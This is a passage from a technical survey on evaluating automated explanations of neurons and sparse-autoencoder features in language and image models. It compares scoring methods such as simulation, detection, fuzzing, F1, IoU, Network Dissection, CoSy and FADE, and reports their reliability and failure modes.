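Paulo and colleagues estimate that testing 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer would cost $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost about $3,600 with a shortcut that gets the predictions for a whole passage at once, or $18,700 token by token. The shortcut needs the model's token probabilities, which companies selling access to the best closed models don't provide.

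The tests measure different things, so their scores can disagree. Across 800 explanations, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing but only 0.44 with detection. One explanation, which began "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the scorer only had to recognize that the marked text was in a link, but 0.19 on simulation, where the model had to predict which parts of the link would be active. Another explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It described the right kind of token but was too vague about the context.

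Paulo and colleagues also used the two tests to compare neurons with SAE features. Neurons are active on far more tokens than SAE features are, so for each token the researchers counted only the 32 or 256 most active neurons. The median scores were:

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with a random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
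| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The explanations of Llama's neurons were barely better than random explanations. The neurons may still have a describable role, because the test also covers their weak activations, and a single explanation often fits only the strong ones.

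Which explanations score best also depends on the test. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), the OpenAI team got its highest scores when it gave the explainer only the five strongest examples, and adding weaker ones lowered the scores. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite when they tested the whole activation range. For one feature, the strongest examples led to an explanation about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.74 on detection. Examples from the whole range led to an explanation that also included "buff" and "Buffy", which scored 0.93. But a wider range of examples can also make an explanation worse. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a clear explanation about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the wider range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

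### Training the explainer and the simulator

GPT-4 had no special training for either of its tasks in the OpenAI project. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce trained a model for each task. They described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writing separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations because the neurons are gated.

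Choi and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B as their simulator, using descriptions paired with real activations. Because it was small and fast, they could write many candidate descriptions of each neuron and keep the one that scored highest. For one neuron, a description about "specific delimited terms" scored 0.04, and one about capital letters such as "A" and "B" scored 0.28. The best description, a list of word fragments that included "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. They then trained an explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions from 2,000 neurons, so that it would produce good ones in fewer attempts. The whole process cost less than five cents per neuron.

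They tested each description on the neuron's 20 strongest held-out excerpts and five random ones. On 100 neurons, their descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert could see the scores and revise, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer produced 25. Scores fell until layer 11 and then rose again, unlike in GPT-2 XL, so later layers are not always harder to explain.

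Choi and colleagues' average of 0.61 is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.15, because the subject model, the texts and the simulator were all different. Choi and colleagues also scored the same descriptions with a larger Llama model that was instructed to act as a simulator but not trained as one. The average fell from 0.61 to 0.38, and the expert's fell from 0.55 to 0.34. Changing the simulator therefore lowered both scores by over a third but did not change the ranking. Their result also fits with Paulo and colleagues' low scores for neurons in a closely related Llama model, since four-fifths of the excerpts in Choi and colleagues' test were those that activated the neuron most strongly.

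### Use in 2026

Researchers still use all three tests. *NeuronScope* (2026), which deals with polysemantic neurons, scores its explanations by the correlation between simulated and real activations on held-out text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calls OpenAI's procedure the dominant framework for automated interpretability. Simulation has also spread to image models. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) replaces the language model with one that estimates whether a concept is present in an image, which makes it practical to test each explanation on 10,000 images.

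Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*) examined how reliable the tests are for SAE features in two language models. They repeated the tests under different conditions and calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. A share of 1 would mean that each feature always got the same score, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor.

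When only the wording of the explanations changed, simulation and detection were reliable, with values between 0.82 and 0.93. Fuzzing was not, with values of 0.24 and 0.27, which suggests that its scores depend on wording as well as meaning. With a new random set of activating examples, no test was reliable. Detection had values of 0.18 and 0.07, and simulation was slightly below zero in both models. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

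Average scores were much steadier than the scores of individual features. A researcher can therefore trust an average over hundreds of units more than a claim that one unit has a good explanation. Comparing two averages still requires care, because van der Ben and colleagues found that choices about the test affected scores more than the type of SAE did.

### From prediction to function

All these tests are based on the idea that, as Oikarinen and Weng put it, a good explanation should let a simulator or a person predict the neuron's activations accurately. If a reader who knows only the explanation can do this on new text, the explanation seems to have captured what the neuron does.

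The score also depends on the simulator. A capable simulator may predict activations correctly from a vague explanation because it models language well, or because the test items contain cues of their own. Some evidence suggests that this effect is limited for simulators without special training. Paulo and colleagues found that random explanations had a median simulation score of −0.02. These simulators evidently needed a relevant explanation to predict well, although the random explanations may also have made their predictions worse.

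Trained simulators are a greater concern. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could learn links between descriptions and activations that people would not recognize, and so give high scores to descriptions that are less useful to people. Bills and colleagues had a similar worry about explanations that predict activations well in ways people can't understand, but they found that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. That result is reassuring about GPT-4 as a simulator, but it isn't evidence about a simulator with different training.

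Simulators can also give a good explanation a low score. One feature studied by Paulo and colleagues responds to some verbs and prepositions that indicate movement or progression. In a passage containing "three months to close down" and "Everybody waited for Mr. Smith to speak", the simulator predicted activity on "waited" and the second "to", but the feature was active on "to close down". The explanation's simulation score was 0.04. The explanation may have been too vague, or a better simulator might have made more accurate predictions from it. Trying other simulators helps to distinguish between these possibilities. When Paulo and colleagues gave the same set of explanations to three models, the median simulation score was 0.26 with Llama 8B, 0.29 with Llama 70B and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

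Even perfect predictions of a neuron's activations would show what activates it, but not how it affects the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. Sometimes the effect on the output is easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but no simple description covers the texts that activate it, and its explanation scored only 0.6 on detection.

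## Precision, recall and the choice of score

Detection and fuzzing, the yes-or-no tests in the previous section, measure how often the scorer answers correctly, but not whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow. An explanation that is too broad predicts activity on inputs where the neuron is inactive, and one that is too narrow misses inputs where it is active. Precision and recall measure these errors separately, while F1 and intersection over union (IoU) combine them into one score.

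### How the four scores work

Suppose an explanation predicts, for every input, whether the neuron will be active. Three counts are needed:

- Hits (H): the explanation predicts activity and the neuron is active.
- False alarms (F): the explanation predicts activity but the neuron is inactive.
- Misses (M): the neuron is active but the explanation doesn't predict it.

The scores are then:

precision = H / (H + F)

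recall = H / (H + M)

F1 = 2H / (2H + F + M)

IoU = H / (H + F + M)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is low if either of them is low. IoU is the number of inputs on which the neuron is both active and predicted to be active, divided by the number on which it is either or both. None of the four scores counts the inputs on which the explanation correctly predicts that the neuron is inactive.

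Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on pets. The probing dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" predicts activity on all six, so it has three hits and three false alarms. "Dog" has two hits and misses the cat.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
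| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

"Pet", "animal" and even "any image at all" have perfect recall, so recall can't show that "pet" is the correct explanation. Precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat", although each covers only some of the neuron's activity. Only IoU and F1 are higher for the correct explanation than for all the others.

F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank explanations of the same neuron in the same order. Their averages over several neurons can rank methods differently, though. If one method gets an IoU of 0.5 on each of two neurons and another gets 0.1 and 0.9, their average IoU is the same, but their average F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.56.

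Papers define precision and recall differently. Some treat the neuron's activity as a prediction of whether the concept is present, which swaps false alarms with misses and therefore precision with recall. The swap does not affect F1 or IoU. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that their recall is what Zhou and others called "precision" in a 2015 study. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reports recall, in the sense used here, as "activation coverage", the share of a neuron's activity that falls within the labelled regions.

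Many researchers measure only recall, or something close to it, by showing people the images on which a neuron is most active and asking whether the explanation fits. This saves the work of labeling the other images, but it cannot detect when the explanation also fits thousands of images on which the neuron is inactive.

### Network Dissection

Computer vision researchers use IoU to judge how well a program outlines objects in a picture. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used it to score neurons in image classifiers. These neurons output a separate number for each location in an image, so each location counts as an input. The method works as follows:

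1. The researchers assembled a set of images with labels for about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels.
2. For each neuron, they found the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across the whole dataset.
3. They enlarged the neuron's map of activations to the size of the image and marked every location above this cut-off as active.
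4. They computed the IoU between the active locations and each concept's pixels over the whole dataset, and kept the concept with the highest IoU.

Bau and colleagues called a neuron a "detector" of its best concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is less lenient than it seems, because the fixed activation cut-off limits how high the IoU can go. If a concept covered 5% of all pixels, a neuron active on 0.5% of all pixels could reach an IoU of at most 0.1, even if every active pixel showed the concept. Changing the 0.04 threshold changed the number of detectors but not how the networks compared with each other. The threshold is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for showing that a label describes one neuron well.

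The researchers also asked people to check the labels. For each neuron in a network that recognizes places, raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and judged whether the label described most of them. Among neurons that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the labels written by people for those layers. The dataset had too few suitable colour and texture labels for the first layer. Because the raters saw only the most active patches, their judgements are weak evidence about precision.

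In another experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether individual neurons are easier to label than arbitrary combinations of neurons. They replaced the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them that preserved all the information. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The labels therefore seem to reflect something about the neurons themselves, not just the information in the layer.

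### Deciding what counts as active

Precision and recall require a cut-off between active and inactive, and the choice can decide the result. The earlier section on variance explained described a neuron with an activation of about 5 on the 1% of tokens that contain a concept and close to 0 on the rest. Suppose the explanation names exactly this concept. In a million tokens, the scores would be:

| Tokens that count as active | Number | Precision | Recall | F1 |
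|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation above 2.5 | about 9,940 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The top 5% | 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Activation above 0 | about 505,000 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The neuron and the explanation are the same in every row, so a low F1 can mean that the cut-off is wrong for that neuron. Correlation avoids this problem because it uses the full range of activations.

### Testing the scores

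Since the scores disagree, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 of them. They reasoned that if an explanation is right, a much narrower or much broader version of it should score lower. They therefore started with a list of which inputs contain the correct concept and changed it in two ways:

- In the missing-labels test, they randomly removed half of the "yes" labels, as if the explanation were too narrow.
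- In the extra-labels test, they randomly changed "no" labels to "yes" until there were twice as many "yes" labels, as if the explanation were too broad.

The researchers then counted the neurons for which the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall by that much for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. They used real neurons and other units from image classifiers and GPT-2 models, as well as simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The concepts for the simulated neurons ranged from those present on half of all inputs to those present on one input in 10,000.

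A separate comparison used neurons whose correct explanations are known. In the last layer of an image classifier, for example, each neuron stands for one class, such as "coffee mug". The researchers scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0.

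Besides the scores already described, the 18 included:

- Accuracy: the share of all inputs that the explanation gets right. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on inactive ones.
- AUC: the chance that a random active input gets a higher prediction than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half.
- AUPRC: the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off for the predictions changes.
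- Cosine similarity: the same as correlation, but without subtracting the averages first.
- Spearman correlation: the correlation between the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves.
- Mean activation difference (MAD): the neuron's average activation on inputs with the concept, minus its average on inputs without it.
- WPMI: a comparison of how probable the concept is on active inputs with how probable it is overall.

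"Reversed" scores in the table are computed with the neuron as the predictor. The two middle columns give the share of real neurons whose score fell, as it should.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Ranking of known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
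| Balanced accuracy, reversed | 64% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| WPMI | 96% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| AUC, reversed | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| MAD | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| AUPRC, reversed | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80% | 60% | 0.34 |
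| Spearman | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

Only the top five passed both tests on real and simulated neurons. Reversed AUPRC came close, but it failed on simulated neurons when the concept was present on half of the inputs. Precision fell for 46% of neurons in the missing-labels test. Removing labels at random doesn't change precision on average, so it rises about as often as it falls.

Random changes to labels may not resemble the mistakes in real explanations, so the researchers repeated the tests on one image classifier with real categories. They replaced each concept with a broader or narrower one from WordNet, a database of how words are related. The same five scores passed these tests.

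### Why rare concepts are a problem

Accuracy and AUC do reasonably well when the concept is common. The trouble starts when it is rare, as most concepts are. Suppose that a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and compare a perfect explanation with one that covers only 5 of the 10 and one that covers all 10 plus 10 others:

| Score | Perfect | Half as broad | Twice as broad |
|---|---|---|---|
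| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Accuracy barely changes because 9,990 of the inputs are easy. An explanation that never predicted any activity would also score 0.999. AUC penalizes the narrow explanation, but it compares the 10 extra inputs with all 9,990 inactive ones, so it barely falls when half of an explanation's positive predictions are wrong. F1 and IoU leave out the easy inputs, so their values here would be the same no matter how rare the concept was.

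Top-and-random sampling causes a similar problem for correlation. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, the extra labels lowered the score for only 60% of real neurons. For simulated neurons that were active on one input in 1,000, the score fell in 2.7% of trials. The neuron is highly active on half of the sample, so the result is closer to recall. Researchers can correct for this by giving each random input more weight, since it represents many more untested inputs, but with only 25 random inputs the corrected score would still be very noisy.

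Rare concepts also require much more data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a measured score can be from its true value. For accuracy, precision, recall and IoU, the error is at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

except with probability δ. The number n depends on the score. For accuracy, it is the number of inputs in the dataset. For precision, it is only the number on which the explanation predicts activity, and for recall the number on which the neuron is active.

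With 10,000 inputs, a concept that is present on one in 1,000, and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.014 for accuracy but 0.43 for precision. Reducing the margin for precision to 0.1 takes 184 inputs with the concept, or about 184,000 inputs overall. If researchers pick the best of 1,000 candidate concepts, they have to divide δ by 1,000, and the total rises to about 530,000. These are worst-case limits, so the typical error is smaller. Accuracy is the easiest score to estimate closely, but it is one of the least informative about rare concepts.

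### What passing the tests does not prove

Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient. A score that fails should not be used alone. Passing scores may still be poor, because the tests cover only two kinds of error, both large, and a drop of just over 0.001 in the score is enough to pass.

Cosine similarity passes the tests but still has a serious flaw. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in one model, cosine similarity became almost useless for ranking explanations, while the other scores didn't change. The added constant doesn't matter to how the model functions, because the next layer can cancel it out. The researchers therefore recommend correlation instead.

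Correlation has the best results overall, but like R², it can be fairly low for an accurate explanation of a rare concept. For the label in the example about cut-offs, the correlation is only about 0.70. The tests show that correlation usually falls when an explanation gets worse, but they don't show that a particular value means the explanation is good.

The ranking of known neurons is also limited because most of them are in the last layer, and the researchers warn that neurons in the middle of a network may be different. Most of the wrong candidates are unrelated concepts rather than slightly broader or narrower ones, which may be why precision did almost as well as F1.

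### An audit of high-scoring explanations

OpenAI used top-and-random sampling to score its explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, so the method's weaknesses matter in practice. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues audited a random sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 of these explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8.

To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and write a sentence around each one. They checked whether the neuron was active on those words. They also checked the sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the explanation.

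The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so the real ones did contain information. But they often predicted activity that didn't occur and missed activity that did. For example, a neuron with the explanation "color-related words" was active in a sentence about shades of violet and pink, but it was inactive on "magenta" and active in a sentence about someone opening a bakery.

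F1 and the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1, so among these neurons, explanations with higher simulation scores didn't tend to have higher F1. However, all 300 explanations had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that weakens any correlation. The result doesn't show that simulation scores are useless for distinguishing explanations that score 0.2 from those that score 0.9.

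The audit gives an example of how an explanation can be half wrong and still get a perfect simulation score. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000", but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five texts with high activations and five random ones. The mistake can affect the score only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If 0.1% of texts do, the chance is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

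In the other 99.5% of tests, the explanation looks perfect. A sample would need about 700 random texts to have an even chance of including "2001", and about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. Writing test sentences from the explanation is far more efficient, because about half of them would contain "2001".

The audit's numbers depend on some strict choices. It counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, which may have lowered recall by including weak activations. It also gave a rare word on GPT-3.5's list as much weight as a common one, so its precision score doesn't measure precision on ordinary text.

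An explanation's wording may also leave unclear exactly what it covers. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It isn't clear whether this includes pasta. A broader reading raises recall but tends to lower precision.

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, try to reduce this ambiguity by writing explanations in a small formal language. It has separate notations for an exact string, for all forms of a word, and for a category such as colours. For example, a long sentence about "54" indicating a year, time or other number became a short expression that matches only the string "54". Overall, these explanations scored about as well as ordinary sentences and were shorter. The categories are still somewhat ambiguous, since someone has to decide what counts as a colour.

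### Generating inputs from an explanation

The same approach works for images. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator to turn an explanation into pictures, typically 50. It records the neuron's activations on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs, then compares the two groups using AUC and a version of MAD. AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one generated picture and one photograph, in which the generated picture produces the higher activation. MAD here is the difference between the two groups' average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the photographs.

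The researchers first tried the method on output neurons with known classes in four image classifiers. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49, which is close to chance. The neurons were slightly more active on generated pictures than on real photographs of the same class.

They then compared three programs that write explanations, using neurons in the second-to-last layer of six models. INVERT had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96, CLIP-Dissect between 0.78 and 0.95, and MILAN between 0.44 and 0.65. INVERT may have an advantage because it chooses explanations by their AUC. MILAN often produces vague explanations such as "white areas" or "nothing", which an image generator can't easily turn into suitable pictures. Its low scores may be partly due to the generator, although an explanation that can't be illustrated is probably not very useful to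 people either.

CoSy remains in use, for example as a benchmark in *LINE* (2026). Tests like this are good at exposing explanations that are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE feature whose published explanation was about web development instructions. Texts written from that explanation didn't activate the feature at all, while texts written from a narrower explanation about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

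Generated inputs don't reveal when an explanation is too narrow. If the pet neuron's explanation is "dog", every generated picture shows a dog and the neuron is active on all of them. No picture shows a cat, so the test can't detect that the explanation leaves cats out. Oikarinen and colleagues make this objection to generated inputs in general, and both of CoSy's scores are similar to ones that failed their missing-labels test. They suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing data, as Huang's team did, and combining the two into F1. In their experiments, combining two scores that each failed a different test usually produced one that passed both.

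### Choosing the inactive inputs

Precision also depends on how many inactive inputs the test includes. Suppose a neuron is active on one token in 1,000, and its explanation matches all of these tokens but also 1% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the explanation's precision is 0.99. On a million tokens of ordinary text, it predicts activity correctly for 1,000 tokens and incorrectly for 9,990, so its precision is 0.09. An explanation can therefore have a high F1 on a balanced test even if most of its predictions of activity on ordinary text are wrong.

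The type of inactive input also matters. Many evaluations use random ones, including *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which uses F1 as a quick check on its descriptions. Random inputs are usually easy to rule out because they are unrelated to the explanation. The tests of SAE features in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also include harder texts, on which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active.

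An explanation may score well against random texts without distinguishing a feature from similar ones. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines a set of explanations in which 101 features share the label "plural nouns". That label can't explain how one of these features differs from the other 100. The paper proposes a test in which a language model judges whether an explanation better fits a text that activates the feature or one that activates a close neighbour. The score is the share of pairs it judges correctly.

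### Separate scores for separate failures

Combining everything into one number makes explanations easy to rank, but it hides the reason for a low score. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore report four scores:

- Clarity: a language model writes texts from the explanation, and the score measures how well the neuron's activations separate these from random natural texts. It equals |2 × AUC − 1|, so it is 0 if the two groups overlap completely and 1 if they are fully separate.
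- Responsiveness: a language model rates natural texts as clearly, partly or not at all expressing the concept. The score uses the same formula to compare the texts that clearly express it with those that don't.
- Purity: with the same ratings, this score measures whether the strongest activations occur only on texts that express the concept. It is an average precision with the neuron as the predictor, so it is closer to recall as defined in this section.
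- Faithfulness: this measures whether changing the neuron's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

The pattern of scores can help diagnose a problem. One unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was just "belt". Clarity was low because texts about belts rarely contain this expression, while responsiveness and purity were high because the natural texts that activated the unit did contain the word "belt". Another unit's explanation described its main role correctly, but low purity showed that the unit also responded to other things.

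Puri and colleagues applied FADE to Choi and colleagues' explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Many explanations with high simulation scores had low purity. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse than average on purity. Puri and colleagues think this is because Choi and colleagues trained their explainer on descriptions chosen for their simulation scores.

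FADE's results also complicate the comparison between neurons and SAE features. These are the average scores for 1,000 randomly chosen units of each type from one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

SAE features did better on natural texts but worse on generated ones. Puri and colleagues found a group of features whose explanations were roughly right but not precise enough to produce texts that activated the features. The problem was worse in larger SAEs, with clarity falling from 0.57 at about 16,000 features to 0.46 at about 65,000, perhaps because the features become more specific and harder to put into words.

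These scores depend on the language model that rates the texts. GPT-4o mini, which did most of the rating, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not expressing the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it, but on only 45% of the texts in between. FADE leaves out these in-between texts. This makes the ratings more reliable, but the scores are then a poor guide to borderline cases, where a vague explanation is most likely to cause problems.

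## Neurons with several roles and roles shared among neurons

When a neuron activates on texts that its explanation doesn't cover, the explanation may be wrong, or it may correctly describe only one of the neuron's roles. If many neurons jointly represent a concept, an explanation may name the concept correctly but still predict any one neuron's activations poorly.

### Roles that the strongest activations hide

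Suppose a neuron in a language model is active on 1,000 tokens of a test text: 600 French words, 300 hexadecimal codes (strings such as "3fa9" that appear in computer files), and 100 tokens with nothing obvious in common. If the activations are around 8 on French words and around 3 on the codes, the 20 strongest examples will all be French. A language model given only these examples will write "French words", and a test on the strongest examples will confirm the explanation. But the recall of "French words" is only 0.6, because it misses 400 of the 1,000 tokens. Adding "or hexadecimal codes" to the explanation raises its recall to 0.9.

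A researcher might reply that weak activations don't matter much. Oikarinen and Weng tested this in ResNet-50 by setting one neuron at a time to zero and measuring how the classifier's results changed on each image. They defined the neuron's impact on an image as

I = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2

Here ΔAcc is the neuron's effect on whether the model classifies the image correctly, as a share of all the model's correct answers. ΔL is its effect on the loss for that image, as a share of the total loss. A positive impact means the neuron helps. The researchers then sorted the images by activation, added up the sizes of the impacts for the top images, and divided by the sum for all images. If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the impact.

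| Images with the highest activations | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Each of the top 100 images matters about seven or eight times as much as an average image, but they are too few to account for much of the neuron's total effect on the classifier's results. MILAN, one of the explanation programs in the CoSy comparison, uses only the top 15 images, so an explanation that fits those images perfectly has been checked on about 0.3% of that effect.

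This measure adds up changes in both directions, so many tiny and perhaps accidental effects can make a large total. It also doesn't show that weaker activations have a separate role. One ResNet-50 neuron that Oikarinen and Weng examined responds to birds throughout its activation range, though the kind of bird varies with the strength of the activation. "Birds" is a reasonable label for that neuron, although it doesn't predict which birds activate it most.

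### When a list stops being an explanation

Adding labels will always raise recall or leave it unchanged, so recall can't tell researchers when to stop. Suppose that the test text in the example contains 750 French words and 400 hexadecimal codes in total. The neuron is inactive on 150 of the French words and 100 of the codes. The scores are then:

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
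| French words | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| French words or hexadecimal codes | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| The same, plus the exact positions of the other 100 tokens | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The last explanation has the best F1, but its 100 extra entries are pure memorization. A list stops being an explanation at about the point where further entries improve the score on the text used to write them but not on other text.

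There is a simple rule for when another label raises IoU. Suppose the label adds h hits and f false alarms. The new hits were previously misses, so they were already part of the union. The union therefore grows only by f, and IoU rises if

h / f > current IoU

Adding "hexadecimal codes" brings 300 hits and 100 false alarms, a ratio of 3, well above 0.52. If the text had contained 6,000 codes and the neuron had been active on the same 300, the ratio would have been 0.05 and IoU would have fallen to 0.13.

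Under this rule, a label needs far more hits per false alarm to improve a good explanation than a poor one. At an IoU of 0.06, a label improves the score if it adds more than 6 hits for every 100 false alarms. A long list of labels with a low IoU may therefore contain many that are wrong most of the time.

### Logical formulas

IoU scores this low are common for image classifiers. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection by replacing its single labels with logical formulas. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognizes places, using images with labels for 1,105 concepts. Their search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then combines each with other concepts using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum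 length.

Explanations limited to one concept had an average IoU of 0.059. Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average to 0.099, and longer formulas added little. For example, Network Dissection labels one of the neurons "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best ten-concept formula for this neuron has an IoU of 0.17. The formula includes several kinds of sports field, such as tennis courts and baseball fields, and excludes football fields and railings.

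The neuron with that formula responds to sports fields other than football fields. The formula is long because the dataset has no label for sports fields in general. Similarly, the objects in another neuron's formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", seem unrelated, but the images all contain vertical rails. The number of terms in a formula is therefore a poor measure of how many roles a neuron has.

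To separate the two cases, Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic. The 31% figure is probably too low for the neurons' whole behaviour, because the method counts a neuron as active only at the top 0.5% of its activations.

They also applied the method to a model that reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Many neurons in this model follow simple rules about words. One is active mainly when "man" appears in the first sentence but not in the second, and it pushes the model towards "contradiction". The better a formula fitted a neuron, the less accurate the model was when that neuron was active (r = −0.60), so a close fit can mean that the neuron relies on a crude shortcut. In the image classifier, the relationship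 was weakly positive (r = 0.31).

They considered one explanation unclear even though its IoU of 0.59 is among the highest in their examples. The formula covers almost any pair of sentences with a noun in the first one, unless the second contains "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". A neuron that is active on most inputs can get a high IoU from a formula that is true of most inputs.

A search that keeps only ten formulas at each step can miss the best one. To avoid this, *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) breaks the IoU of a formula into smaller counts, such as how often the neuron is active on places with a particular label. This works for AND, OR and AND NOT because none of them is true when both concepts are absent.

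La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, address the weaker activations. They divide a neuron's activation range into five parts and find a separate formula for each, computing the IoU only for activations between that part's lower and upper limits. This covers the whole range, but Oikarinen and Weng object that the result is hard to understand because each neuron gets 15 concepts that interact in complicated ways.

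The results of any method with cut-offs also depend on where the cut-offs are set. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that when high activations are rare, many of the examples above a cut-off are only just above it. Moving the cut-off slightly can then change many of the examples and make the unit seem to have a different meaning. They recommend weighting each image by how strongly it activates the unit instead of using a sharp cut-off.

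### Weighted lists of concepts

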